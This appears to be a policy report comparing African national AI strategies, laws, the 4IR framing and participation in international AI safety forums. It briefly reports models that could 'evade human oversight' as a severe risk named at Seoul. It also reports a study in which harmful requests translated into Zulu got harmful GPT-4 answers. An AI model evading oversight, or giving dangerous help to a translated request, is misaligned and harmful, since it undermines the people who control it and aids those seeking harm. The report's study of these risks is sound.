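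| Ethical concerns | High | High | Extreme | Ethics principles and awareness campaigns |
| Data security breaches | Medium | High | High | Encryption and access controls |
| Slow adoption by companies | Medium | Medium | Medium | Tax incentives |
| Rapid technological change | High | Medium | High | Continuous monitoring of AI trends |

Existential risks, the arms race and goal alignment no longer appear. The last row of the table comes closest to frontier AI, but the risk it describes is that Nigeria may fail to keep up with rapid progress. Monitoring trends is the only remedy that might give warning of a dangerous model. The table also lists companies adopting AI too slowly as a risk, but not companies adopting it too fast. None of the remedies requires the ministry to plan for a severe accident or attack.

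The governance pillar partly fills this gap. In it, the ministry proposed a National AI Risk Management Framework, with procedures for finding, assessing and reducing "potential safety and security risks". The ministry also wanted an independent body to review how organisations use AI, and an ethics assessment of AI projects before deployment. A capable official could use the framework to return to the 25 risk factors. But the planned study of future disruption deals mainly with jobs, skills and inequality, so no part of the strategy would clearly cover frontier risk.

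The drafters at least considered safety as a separate subject. A diagram matching the groups at the April 2024 workshop to the strategy's pillars shows a group called "Safety and Regulation", but the written list just before it includes only the other seven.

The 2025 version probably kept much of the chapter, since the reference list published by NCAIR still includes the PwC, NIST, KPMG, McKinsey and World Economic Forum sources. But the draft cited no sources for the list of risk factors or the matrix, so the reference list cannot show whether they were kept. Whether Nigeria's final strategy still mentions existential risks is unconfirmed.

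Buza and Taha report that the 2025 strategy refers to the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by 28 countries and the European Union on the risks of frontier AI. They also report that the strategy's 34 implementation measures fall under three objectives: economic growth, social development and technological leadership. Safety is not one of the objectives, though some of the measures may serve it.

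### Misuse in Kenya and precautions in Rwanda

Kenya's ministry is more specific about how people could misuse AI. The introduction to the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* gives "automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns, or unauthorised surveillance" as examples and promises frameworks to protect against them. The ministry also defines AI governance to include oversight, risk management and accountability as well as policies and guidelines.

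Cyberattacks are the closest of the three to frontier risk, because better models can find and exploit software weaknesses faster. Disinformation and surveillance need much less capable systems, and Kenyans already have reason to worry about both. The word "unauthorised" covers a company that tracks people without permission, but perhaps not a police force that has permission and uses it to track protesters. The ministry names security among the sectors where it wants more AI, so the government is likely to buy surveillance tools as well as protecting people from them.

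The ministry lists labour disruption first among Kenyans' own concerns, which also include a global AI race. Labour disruption can happen without any misuse. If a call centre dismisses its staff because a chatbot works as intended, no cybersecurity rule would help them. The race is closer to frontier risk, but a citizen who mentions it may fear that Kenya will lose, which is a reason to move faster, or that the leading countries will be reckless, which is a reason for caution.

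Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation writes that AI needs "ethical and safety precautions" so that it benefits citizens and does not harm them. The main precaution is a set of guidelines from the utilities regulator, and these cover risks from a system's design to its use. The ministry planned to measure success by the number of companies and public institutions that use the guidelines. This suggests the guidelines were voluntary, because a regulator would also count breaches of a binding rule.

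The planned Responsible AI Office was to coordinate the policy and promote responsible AI, but the published summary gives it no power to inspect or stop a system. The regulator was also to run sandboxes, in which companies try out new AI products under supervision. A sandbox is a kind of safety test, but joining is usually voluntary, so companies with the riskiest products may stay away. The plan is stricter with cloud providers, which must register under the data protection law and undergo compliance audits.

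The summary of Rwanda's AI policy does not mention incident reporting or frontier risk. Timing explains some of this, because the drafters had a full text more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few governments had a policy on frontier models. But Cabinet approved the policy only after that release, so there was some time to add these topics.

### Laws and bills

The rules that already bind companies come mostly from laws that are not about AI. Nigeria has the most detailed examples, and some are stricter than anything in its strategy's table of mitigations. Its data protection act gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing. A directive that took effect in September 2025 also requires organisations that use AI on personal data to test it in a low-risk setting first, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if they cannot adequately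 reduce the risks. These duties come close to a basic safety regime, but they apply only where personal data is used, so an AI system that controls a power station might not be covered.

Buza and Taha, who produced their survey with the group AI Safety Nigeria, describe other rules that apply to particular industries or buyers:

- The central bank requires yearly independent checks of the AI models that financial institutions use against money laundering, including checks for accuracy and bias.
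- The telecoms regulator's new code would make internet providers give notice before they use AI to manage networks or deal with customers. The code was due to apply from August 2026, but a ministry directive in July may have delayed it.
- Federal bodies need approval from the government's IT agency to buy AI systems worth 10 million naira or more.

Nigeria's cybercrime law also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Because the law is about cybercrime, it would help after an AI-assisted hack but probably not after a medical chatbot gave hundreds of patients the wrong dose.

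Several bills would add rules specifically for AI. The main ones pending in July 2026 were these:

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria: National AI Regulatory Authority Bill | House, October 2024 | Create a central authority to enforce AI policies and standards |
| Nigeria: National AI Commission Bill | Senate, February 2025 | Create a separate AI regulator |
| Nigeria: Nigerian AI Bill | House, October 2025 | Set rules for developing, deploying and governing AI |
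| Kenya: AI Bill | Senate, February 2026 | Create an AI commissioner and set duties for providers, deployers and users |

*Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in December 2024 Nigerian legislators consolidated AI bills introduced between 2021 and 2024 for a second reading. The two chambers now have competing proposals for a regulator and would have to reconcile them. The full texts of the bills are not public, so it is impossible to say whether any of them covers frontier models.

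Kenya's bill would require risk and human rights impact assessments, human oversight, record-keeping, and safeguards for accuracy and cybersecurity. It reached the Senate eleven months after the ministry proposed waiting for AI to mature before passing a law. Buza and Taha's summary does not mention extra duties for the most capable models.

Buza and Taha list no AI bill in Rwanda or South Africa. Rwanda instead has a new National AI Agency, which is responsible for governance as well as adoption and investment. An agency responsible for adoption may hesitate to stop a system it helped launch. In South Africa, an AI Act was still only being discussed in Parliament in late November, and the withdrawn draft had mentioned sector-specific legislation only as an option.

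### Should frontier risk be an African priority?

The argument for putting present harms first is that money and staff are scarce. African Arguments' *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* warns that parts of the technology may be in use before Nigeria has policies to regulate it. Its example is GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that helps people use government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. If the assistant gives a pensioner the wrong list of documents, she may waste a day travelling and miss a month's payment. A complaints office could correct such mistakes now, without staff who know how to test a frontier model.

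Nigerian specialists have made a similar argument about security, warning that adopting AI without safeguards could turn a breakthrough into "a national vulnerability" (reported by Akintaro, 2025, in *Nigeria’s AI ambitions face risk without governance and security, say experts*). *Priorities for Africa* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, takes a middle position on more distant dangers, describing questions about superintelligence as "hypothetical yet serious".

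Testing frontier models is also expensive. The British government's AI Security Institute, which does this work, has had a budget of about £66 million a year, more than Rwanda planned to spend on its entire AI policy over five years. Even with that money, a Rwandan institute could not make an American company delay a release, though it could do much more about a faulty system in a Kigali hospital.

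South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies reached much the same conclusion in its draft. It distinguished the applications people use from the underlying models and the infrastructure that runs them. It wanted legal safeguards to cover applications first because they affect people's safety and rights most directly.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, by Cecil Abungu and several colleagues, makes the opposing argument that a country can suffer from frontier AI without developing it. Abungu founded the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi. A cyberattack or an engineered disease can cross borders easily, and a country with fewer security specialists or hospital beds may suffer more from either. A government that waits for a local AI industry before studying the danger may start too late.

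Software flaws discovered in October 2026 show how this exposure works. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that news of the flaws leaked early and that many people feared attackers using AI would exploit them before they were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

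A county government in Kenya with an unpatched PHP website would have faced the same danger as the BBC, probably with fewer people to deal with it. Kenya's government had no say over the models, the audits or the timing of the announcement. The incident therefore supports the argument about exposure, but it is weaker evidence of catastrophe. The researchers were trying to make the software safer, and by 26 October attacks had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers, with no reports of mass exploitation. The most useful response was routine maintenance, which meant knowing which government websites used PHP and installing the update quickly.

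Many African AI safety researchers do not accept a strict choice between the two priorities. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues include job losses, election deepfakes and dependence on foreign technology among the continent's safety risks. They propose an African AI safety institute, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. They use "safety" much more broadly than frontier developers usually do, which makes the subject easier for an African finance ministry to support. But a small institute with such a broad agenda might never get to the most severe risks.

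The language tests show how the two concerns can overlap. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave harmful answers about half the time, but almost never did so in English. Newer models may well do better, but a company that tests mainly in English could miss such a weakness. Zulu speakers would be more exposed to bad answers in daily use, and anyone in the world could exploit the weakness to get dangerous help. South African testers might have an advantage over a laboratory in California in finding such problems.

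Incident reporting and quick software repairs would also serve both sides, and neither requires a frontier laboratory. Competition for money begins with more specialised work, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Few African governments could justify paying for such tests on their own, especially when other countries may share their results. They would still need a few people who can understand those results and warn hospitals, banks and electricity companies.

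A country without frontier developers may also have more influence over foreign companies than the first argument implies. Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over its treatment of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. A similar regulator for AI could require a company to provide safety information as a condition of doing business in Nigeria. The company would have reason to cooperate because Nigeria has more than 200 million people. Rwanda, with about 14 million people, has much less bargaining power, so it would gain more from a shared African institute that could make such demands for many countries.

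## Did the phrase cause these choices?

The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" probably did not lead the four governments to put skills and growth first. They had similar priorities years before Klaus Schwab popularised the phrase, and Ghana's government chose much the same priorities without using it in the main text of its strategy. There is better evidence that the phrase shaped institutions, above all South Africa's presidential commission.

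If the 4IR framing shaped the strategies, governments should have encountered the phrase before they settled on their priorities, drafters should have used it to justify those priorities, and strategies without it should look different. Failing these tests would count heavily against the claim, but passing them would not prove it, because a minister who already wants a training programme may pick up a fashionable phrase to help sell it.

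### Which came first?

Schwab's essay appeared in December 2015. By then, all four governments had published long-term plans with familiar aims.

| Country | Earlier plan | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | National Development Plan, 2012 | Less poverty, unemployment and inequality by 2030 |
| Rwanda | Vision 2020, published in 2000 | A knowledge-based, middle-income economy |
| Nigeria | Vision 20:2020, 2009 | A place among the world's 20 largest economies |
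| Kenya | Vision 2030, 2008 | A globally competitive, industrialising country |

The goals of growth and competitiveness therefore did not come from the phrase. Governments chose AI as a way to pursue them more recently, and the timing fits better with the claim that the phrase caused that choice. Nigerian ministers were talking about the Fourth Industrial Revolution five years before their government drafted an AI strategy, and South Africa's commission recommended an AI institute two years before one opened.

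Only some drafters used the phrase to justify their choices. South Africa's commission based its case for speed on the phrase, and Kenya's ministry used it to defend a focus on AI, but the Nigerian and Rwandan texts did not use it to justify any priority.

Schwab's theory had even less influence than his phrase. He described a fusion of technologies, so a government following his theory would have planned for several at once, and only South Africa's commission did. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, argues that African governments now emphasise AI so much that it "crowds out" other digital technologies, which is nearly the opposite of what Schwab's theory implies they should do.

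### Strategies with and without the phrase

Ghana is the most useful comparison. The *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, covers the years to 2035. In the foreword, the minister announces "a profound technological revolution" but does not call it the fourth. The first two of the strategy's eight pillars are AI education and jobs for young people. The ministry wants to train more than a million "AI-ready" young people by 2033, and it projects that AI will add 500 billion cedis to GDP by 2035.

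These priorities predate the current version of the strategy. The OECD's catalogue entry on the previous version, *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2023–2033* (2026), also describes eight pillars, beginning with education and youth employment.

A government evidently doesn't need to believe in a Fourth Industrial Revolution to make hurried and implausible plans. In some respects Ghana's ministry is more ambitious than any of the four governments that used the phrase. It wants a private Ghanaian company to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and to compete with the leading American and Chinese developers. To power the computers, it wants to multiply the country's energy capacity by between three and ten every year from 2027 to 2035. Even tripling it each year for eight years would give Ghana several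 times as much electricity capacity as the whole world has today.

The strategy's chapter on risk covers bias, privacy, deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs, but not AGI. The action plan is stronger because it includes an office responsible for incident reporting, tools for auditing AI systems, and early warning of misuse such as terrorism. That is more than Rwanda's published summary offers, but the action plan still contains nothing on the dangers of AGI, which the ministry hopes a Ghanaian laboratory will build.

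Zimbabwe launched its strategy on 13 March 2026, six weeks before Ghana. Its ICT minister, Tatenda Mavetera, said the strategy showed "our commitment to the Fourth Industrial Revolution", according to Zimbabwe Now's *Zimbabwe Launches National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation*, from the United Nations in Zimbabwe, also uses the phrase. *Zimbabwe Targets AI-Driven Growth Under New National Strategy* (Kassouwi, 2026) lists the strategy's concerns as talent, control over infrastructure, adoption and ethical governance.

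Egypt differs from both. The second edition of the *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which covers 2025 to 2030, calls AI "one of the main characteristics of the 4th industrial revolution" in its background chapter. But governance is the first of its six pillars, and the first objective includes a system of AI regulation and the beginnings of a regulator.

| Strategy | Use of the phrase | Listed first | Place of governance |
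|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 2025 | Not in the main text | AI education | Joined with data access, fourth of eight pillars |
| Zimbabwe, 2026 | In the minister's launch speech | Talent | Last of four concerns |
| Egypt, 2025 | In the background chapter | Governance | First of six pillars |

Ghana's order resembles Zimbabwe's, and Egypt's is the exception. If the phrase had decided the order, Ghana would be the exception. Three countries are too few to settle the question, however. The Egyptian government has set numerical goals for the technology sector's share of GDP, AI use by workers and the public, the number of AI specialists (30,000) and AI companies (more than 250), and an increase in research papers. None of these goals measures governance, so Egypt's aims may be closer to those of the other two countries than its pillars suggest.

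The comparison also tests only the phrase, because Ghana's strategy shares some of the urgency that came with it. The ministry writes of an "AI race" and of a continent that "still lags behind". But President John Mahama said at the launch that technology is not destiny and depends on human choices, according to the ministry's *Ghana launches national AI strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026). Schwab had called the change inevitable, but Mahama argued for a competitive digital economy without making that claim.

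### Jobs, advisers and timing

The need for jobs best explains why the strategies put skills first, since any government with many young people out of work has a reason to promise training, whoever advises it. Ghana's ministry calls youth employment "a critical national priority". The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026) lists human capital first among Zambia's priorities. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, Zambia got its main technical help from the Tony Blair Institute, with contributions from Finland and an American aid programme. Rwanda and Ghana had German support and a different group of consultants, but chose the same first priority.

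Unemployment doesn't explain why a ministry would choose AI training, since it could also create jobs by training nurses or electricians. Excitement about AI, the money available for it and advisers' expectations probably mattered more for that choice.

Advisers have left clearer traces in the texts than Schwab has. Ghana's ministry thanks The Future Society for leading the policy analysis and GIZ for technical and financial help, and both had also worked on Rwanda's policy. The two documents have several things in common:

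- Both sort their main themes into "enablers" and "accelerators", though Rwanda's ministry adds ethics as a "safeguard".
- Both describe AI as "a momentous opportunity" for the country.
- Rwanda's summary describes the opportunities as "inextricably connected with serious risks", while the Ghanaian minister's foreword has them "inextricably linked with substantial risks".

The three matches together are hard to explain without shared authors or a shared template, though any one could be a coincidence. They also make Ghana a less independent comparison, because advisers who had absorbed the 4IR framing could have brought its assumptions there without using the phrase. Still, advisers' influence would explain the structure and wording of these strategies better than their aims, which both governments already had.

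Donors may also have influenced what governments left out. Ndaka suggests that Rwanda, Egypt and Mauritius kept their plans for regulation vague to avoid upsetting powerful technology investors and donors. That is plausible, but she infers the motive from the texts. Kenya's research funding shows why a government might be careful. Its strategy aims to make the country a net exporter of AI, yet foreign governments and multinational companies provide most of the money for AI research there, according to Thiga (2026) in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*.

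UNESCO probably had the most influence on the ethics chapters. In 2021, 193 countries agreed to its recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Ghana's ministry promises to align its strategy fully with it. UNESCO also runs readiness assessments, in which countries review their laws, skills and institutions using a common method. Governments that answer the same questions tend to write similar chapters. Such assessments informed the strategies of Kenya and Zimbabwe. Another will shape Zambia's next policy, according to Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026).

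UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics deals mainly with human rights, fairness, privacy, culture and the environment, and member states adopted it a year before the release of ChatGPT. This helps explain why African strategies have so many ethical principles and so little on frontier risk, but not why they are so enthusiastic about growth.

The influence of technology companies is harder to isolate because they often want what governments want. Both Google and almost every education minister favour training, for example. Cloud computing is a better test, since renting it mainly benefits the companies that sell it. Ghana's ministry plans to ask Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia for cheap access for start-ups, but it also plans to build national computing capacity. Nigeria's ministry took a similar approach. The companies seem to have gained a role in the plans but not control over them.

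Timing explains much of the change within countries. Egypt's first strategy, from 2021, focused on building skills, international cooperation and using AI in government (International Science Council, 2026). The second edition, written after what the government calls a complete change in the industry's development, begins with governance.

Mauritius followed a similar path. The OECD's *Mauritius AI Strategy* (2025) describes the country's 2018 strategy as making AI "a cornerstone of the next development model". According to another OECD entry, the 2018 strategy responded to countries racing to adopt AI and sought to ensure that Mauritius was "not left behind". TechCabal's *Mauritius’ new AI policy makes ethics mandatory, not optional* reports that the new strategy starts from governance and ethics. UNDP provided technical support for the new strategy, so a change of advisers may have contributed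 to this change.

South Africa also shifted toward governance between its 2020 commission and its 2026 draft, although the draft still contained Schwab's words. All three countries put more emphasis on governance as AI improved, and at least two of them were still using the phrase.

Rwanda's text came early, so timing excuses its omissions better than it excuses those in later texts. Kenya's ministry published its strategy in March 2025, and the Global Center on AI Governance criticises it for not defining a role for Kenya in safety research or rules for advanced AI. Ghana's ministry clearly knew about AGI by December 2025. The omissions in these later texts are better evidence that the ministries chose to leave the subject out, or at least gave it low priority.

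### Is "development" the real organising idea?

*Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, an essay published in April 2026 by the American law and policy forum Just Security, blames a different word, "development". It argues that all these strategies are organised around development, and that this leaves governments unable to refuse a harmful arrangement because almost any arrangement counts as development.

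The essay first cites the African Union, which asks foreign partners to help Africa adopt AI faster but also warns that outside influence may undermine sovereignty. The Union invokes development for both positions, so the word doesn't help a ministry decide what to do when they conflict. In Kenya, a more concrete case, workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling traumatic material for OpenAI. A government can describe such work as jobs for young people or as exploitation, and "development" fits either description.

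Just Security reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google helped create Nigeria's strategy workshop, and that Google committed $2.1 million to support the strategy's implementation. In most industries, people would see a conflict of interest if companies helped write the plan for governing them. The essay argues that the language of development makes these companies look like partners instead.

A South African copyright dispute shows that the problem is older than AI. Supporters of a reform bill said it would give visually impaired people access to books, which is a development aim. Over the bill, the United States threatened to withdraw $2.38 billion in trade benefits granted under a programme that is also meant to promote development.

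The essay is persuasive about how vague the word "development" is, but less so about the word's effects. If "development" can justify both accepting and refusing an offer, something else must decide which a government does. Money and bargaining power are more likely explanations. In the copyright case, the trade benefits gave the United States its leverage, and a more precise word in the bill would not have removed it. The same reasoning applies to "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which is just as vague.

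Governments that speak of development have also penalized foreign companies or planned to restrict them. Nigeria fined Meta. Ghana's ministry plans to build a language model called GhanaChat and require every government agency to use it, partly so that officials stop sending confidential information to foreign AI systems. It also wants to reserve 80% of a planned collection of Ghanaian data for people with a Ghanaian identity card, though these measures may prove impractical.

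None of them would help a data labeller, however, and here the essay's practical advice is sound. Just Security recommends replacing general commitments with duties that an inspector can check, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced AI workers, mental health care for content moderators and independent safety audits. It would keep "development" for diplomacy, where a word many governments can accept is useful.

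### Opportunity and the fear of missing out

In *Strategy as Governance* (2025), Kinfe Yilma, a law lecturer at Leeds, and Kebene Wodajo of ETH Zurich explain the pattern without invoking the Fourth Industrial Revolution. They find that African AI policies share a heavy emphasis on what AI could do for longstanding social and economic problems. They consider this understandable given the scale of those problems, but believe AI hype has encouraged it, and they call the resulting approach to governance "impromptu".

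Yilma and Wodajo argue that governments wrote strategies out of "the fear of missing out" as the European Union and others produced rules for AI, and that drafters borrowed from abroad without a clear African vision to guide them. They cite Ethiopia's draft AI law, which largely follows the European approach of sorting systems by risk and banning some of them. They also report that the African Union did most of the work on its continental strategy between April and July 2024, in time for negotiations at the United Nations.

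This fear differs from the one in the 4IR framing. South Africa's commission worried about missing a technology, while Yilma and Wodajo describe governments worried about having no policy when others did. A government can relieve the second worry by publishing a policy, even if no one carries it out. That would help explain why Nigeria's 2024 draft gave only headings for its implementation plan.

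The account fits the African Union better than it fits the early national strategies. Mauritius published its first strategy in 2018 and Rwanda began drafting in July 2020, both before the European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021. European rules therefore cannot have prompted either strategy, although strategies from other countries might have. The article also understates how far legislation had progressed. It names Morocco and Ethiopia as the only countries with a legislative process on AI, but a bill for an AI regulator had been before Nigeria's House of Representatives since October 2024.

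Yilma and Wodajo partly answer the Just Security essay. They treat a strategy as a statement of long-term aims that laws and institutions must then put into effect, and on that view, nobody should expect a strategy to forbid anything. But they share the essay's main concern, warning that African governments will be "settling for less" than other regions if robust rules do not follow.

### How strong is the evidence in each country?

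The grades below rate how strongly the phrase influenced each choice. "Strong" means documents show the link and the result is hard to imagine without the 4IR framing. "Moderate" means the link is visible but another explanation fits about as well. "Weak" means the phrase was present but little seems to have depended on it.

| Country | Institutions | Wording | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Strong | Strong in 2020, moderate in 2026 | Weak, except on regulation in 2020 |
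| Rwanda | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Nigeria | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Kenya | No documented link | Moderate | Weak |

The evidence that the phrase influenced policy is strongest in South Africa, where the commission took its name and subject from the phrase and the AI institute followed from the commission's work. The phrase had a narrower effect on priorities. The commission did not want laws to slow the adoption of 4IR, but the 2026 draft still proposed a regulator, and the commission's broader goals came from the National Development Plan. The commission's proposal to reserve training money for 4IR courses could have changed spending, but it is weaker evidence of influence than a budget would be.

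In Rwanda, the evidence that the World Economic Forum had influence is stronger than the evidence that the phrase did. The Forum could have offered the Kigali centre under another name, as it did with its centre in Pretoria in 2025. The government chose the centre's subjects, so the centre may have helped Rwanda pursue its existing plans without changing them.

Nigeria gets the lowest grades of the countries with any documented link. Its AI and robotics centre covers many 4IR technologies, but nothing shows that it was created because of the phrase. The one clear use of the phrase in the 2024 draft is not tied to any project or target.

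Kenya's ministry echoed Schwab's wording when it defended its focus on AI. But donors were already paying for an AI strategy by then, so the ministry was probably using the wording to defend a decision that it and its funders had already made.

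## What part do the four countries play in international AI governance?

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have taken part in international talks on frontier AI since 2023, although their strategies contain little on managing its risks. Kenya has been the most involved and is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. South Africa, which proposed the strongest domestic oversight, joined neither of the early declarations on severe risk, but it led the G20's work on AI in 2025.

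A government's AI strategy is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will join a safety forum. The strategy is more useful for predicting what its ministers will ask for abroad, which is mostly computing power, money, skills and a say in the rules.

### Who joined what

Britain began the main series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and the agenda moved from severe risks towards growth and access. The United Nations (UN) meanwhile created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue open to all its members.

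| Forum | Kenya | Nigeria | Rwanda | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Seoul leaders' statement on safety science, 2024 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Network of AI safety institutes, from 2024 | Member | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
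| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Adviser | Adviser | Adviser | Not listed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Africa Declaration, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed and hosted | Signed |
| G20 work on AI, 2025 | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member | Chair |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Not listed | Endorsed | Not listed |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | No member | One member | No member | One member |
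| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Open to all | Open to all | Minister spoke | Open to all |

"Not listed" means only that the country is missing from the published list. Its government may have declined, missed a deadline or not been invited.

Computer Weekly lists 28 countries and the European Union as signatories of the Bletchley Declaration. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*, and the Nigerian and Rwandan ICT ministers, Bosun Tijani and Paula Ingabire, attended the summit in person.

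The Seoul summit produced two texts. Ministers from 27 countries, including the same three African ones, endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). According to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), they named "severe risks", such as a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or that could "evade human oversight". They also agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. A day earlier, leaders of ten countries and the European Union, with no African government among them, had issued the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

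The network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya joined as the only African member, represented by Philip Thigo, its special envoy for technology (Kenya News Agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) still lists Kenya among the ten members. Germany and Italy both endorsed the leaders' statement in Seoul but belong to the network only through the European Union.

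The Bletchley governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, and nominated advisers to it. For the January 2025 edition, Kenya nominated Nusu Mwamanzi and Nigeria nominated Olubunmi Ajala, the head of its state AI centre. Rwanda nominated Crystal Rugege, who ran the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali. Rwanda's expert on frontier risk therefore came from an institution named after Schwab's revolution, although the published summary of the country's AI policy does not mention such risk.

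### Do quiet strategies keep governments away?

Rwanda's AI policy omits severe risks, but that did not keep the government out of international safety forums. Rwanda was the only one of the four countries with an adopted AI policy when the Bletchley summit met. It signed the declaration there, signed again in Seoul and nominated an adviser to the safety report.

Kenya and Nigeria signed both early declarations before they had published any AI strategy. Kenya also joined the network four months before its strategy appeared, so the strategy can't explain that decision. South Africa's 2026 draft proposed a safety institute and more policy for highly capable models, yet the country was absent from both declarations and is still outside the network.

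The forums may have influenced the strategies. Nigeria's draft, published nine months after Tijani went to Bletchley, listed existential risks, and the 2025 version refers to the Bletchley declaration, though business sources seem to have supplied much of the material on risk. But Kenya's ministry published its strategy soon after joining the network and still defined no role for the country in safety research.

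Invitations probably explain more, since the British government chose whom to invite to Bletchley and the Seoul summit drew largely on the same group. South Africa had no evident objection to signing summit statements. It signed the Paris statement along with the other three countries, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. But that statement was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI, so signing it is little evidence of the South African government's view of severe risk. The United States and Britain declined to sign.

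The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 is the hardest case to explain. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 endorsing countries, including the United States, China, Kenya and Rwanda, but not Nigeria or South Africa. It covers affordable access to AI, skills, research infrastructure and economic growth, which are much the same as the priorities in the Nigerian and South African plans. It does not use the word "safety" and describes most of the initiatives it mentions as voluntary. If governments signed declarations according to their priorities, Nigeria and South Africa should have endorsed this one before any other.

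Membership of the UN's scientific panel depends even less on national policy, because its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They include Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, and Rita Orji, a Nigerian who works in Canada. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight members from African countries, at least four of whom hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. No Kenyan is on the panel, but the Ethiopian member runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

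### The Kigali summit and the Africa Declaration

Rwanda gained most of its influence by hosting meetings. The Kigali centre and the ICT ministry held the first Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025 with the World Economic Forum. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) gives the theme as "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend", with an emphasis on economic opportunities for the continent's workers. The same link between AI and jobs appears throughout the national strategies.

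Ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at the Global AI Summit on Africa on 4 April. According to *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa* (Omilana, 2025), Smart Africa, the alliance of African governments, coordinated the text with the Kigali centre and Qhala, a Kenyan technology company. The same source reports that the Gates Foundation supported the launch. The organisations that shaped Rwanda's domestic AI plans therefore also helped produce the continental declaration.

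The published list of signatories includes all four countries in this comparison. It has 52 countries in total, as well as the African Union and Smart Africa, though Ingabire later put the number of countries at 49. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which accuses Rwanda of backing rebels on its territory, is not on the list.

In the declaration, reprinted as AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the governments made commitments in seven areas:

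- **Talent:** AI teaching for young people at all levels, and stronger doctoral programmes
- **Data:** shared African data sets for health, farming, education and climate
- **Computing:** regional data centres that researchers and start-ups can afford to use
- **Market:** an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and support for companies that want to expand across borders
- **Investment:** a $60 billion Africa AI Fund
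- **Governance:** national policies aligned with the African Union's strategy
- **Cooperation:** an Africa AI Council

The $60 billion fund is the most striking promise. Divided equally among 52 countries, it would come to about $1.15 billion each, close to what Kenya's minister said his country's strategy alone would cost, so the total is less extravagant than it sounds. But the signatories did not say how much any government, company or foundation would contribute, and a declaration signed by ministers does not oblige anyone to pay.

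The Africa AI Council could prove more useful because it needs far less money. Smart Africa's steering committee, which the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union co-chair, is to lead it. The council is meant to draw on experts from government, business, universities and civil society and to shape Africa's position in the global AI economy, a task that concerns markets more than rules. Its members could still agree on a common position on model testing or incident reporting if someone put those subjects on the agenda.

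The signatories addressed safety in the declaration but did not make it a separate commitment. They cited the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits in the preamble, called for safeguards to prevent harm, and wanted the fund to support a "safe, inclusive, and competitive" AI economy. They also endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel to study risks and opportunities. They did not mention testing of frontier models, risk thresholds or a system for reporting accidents.

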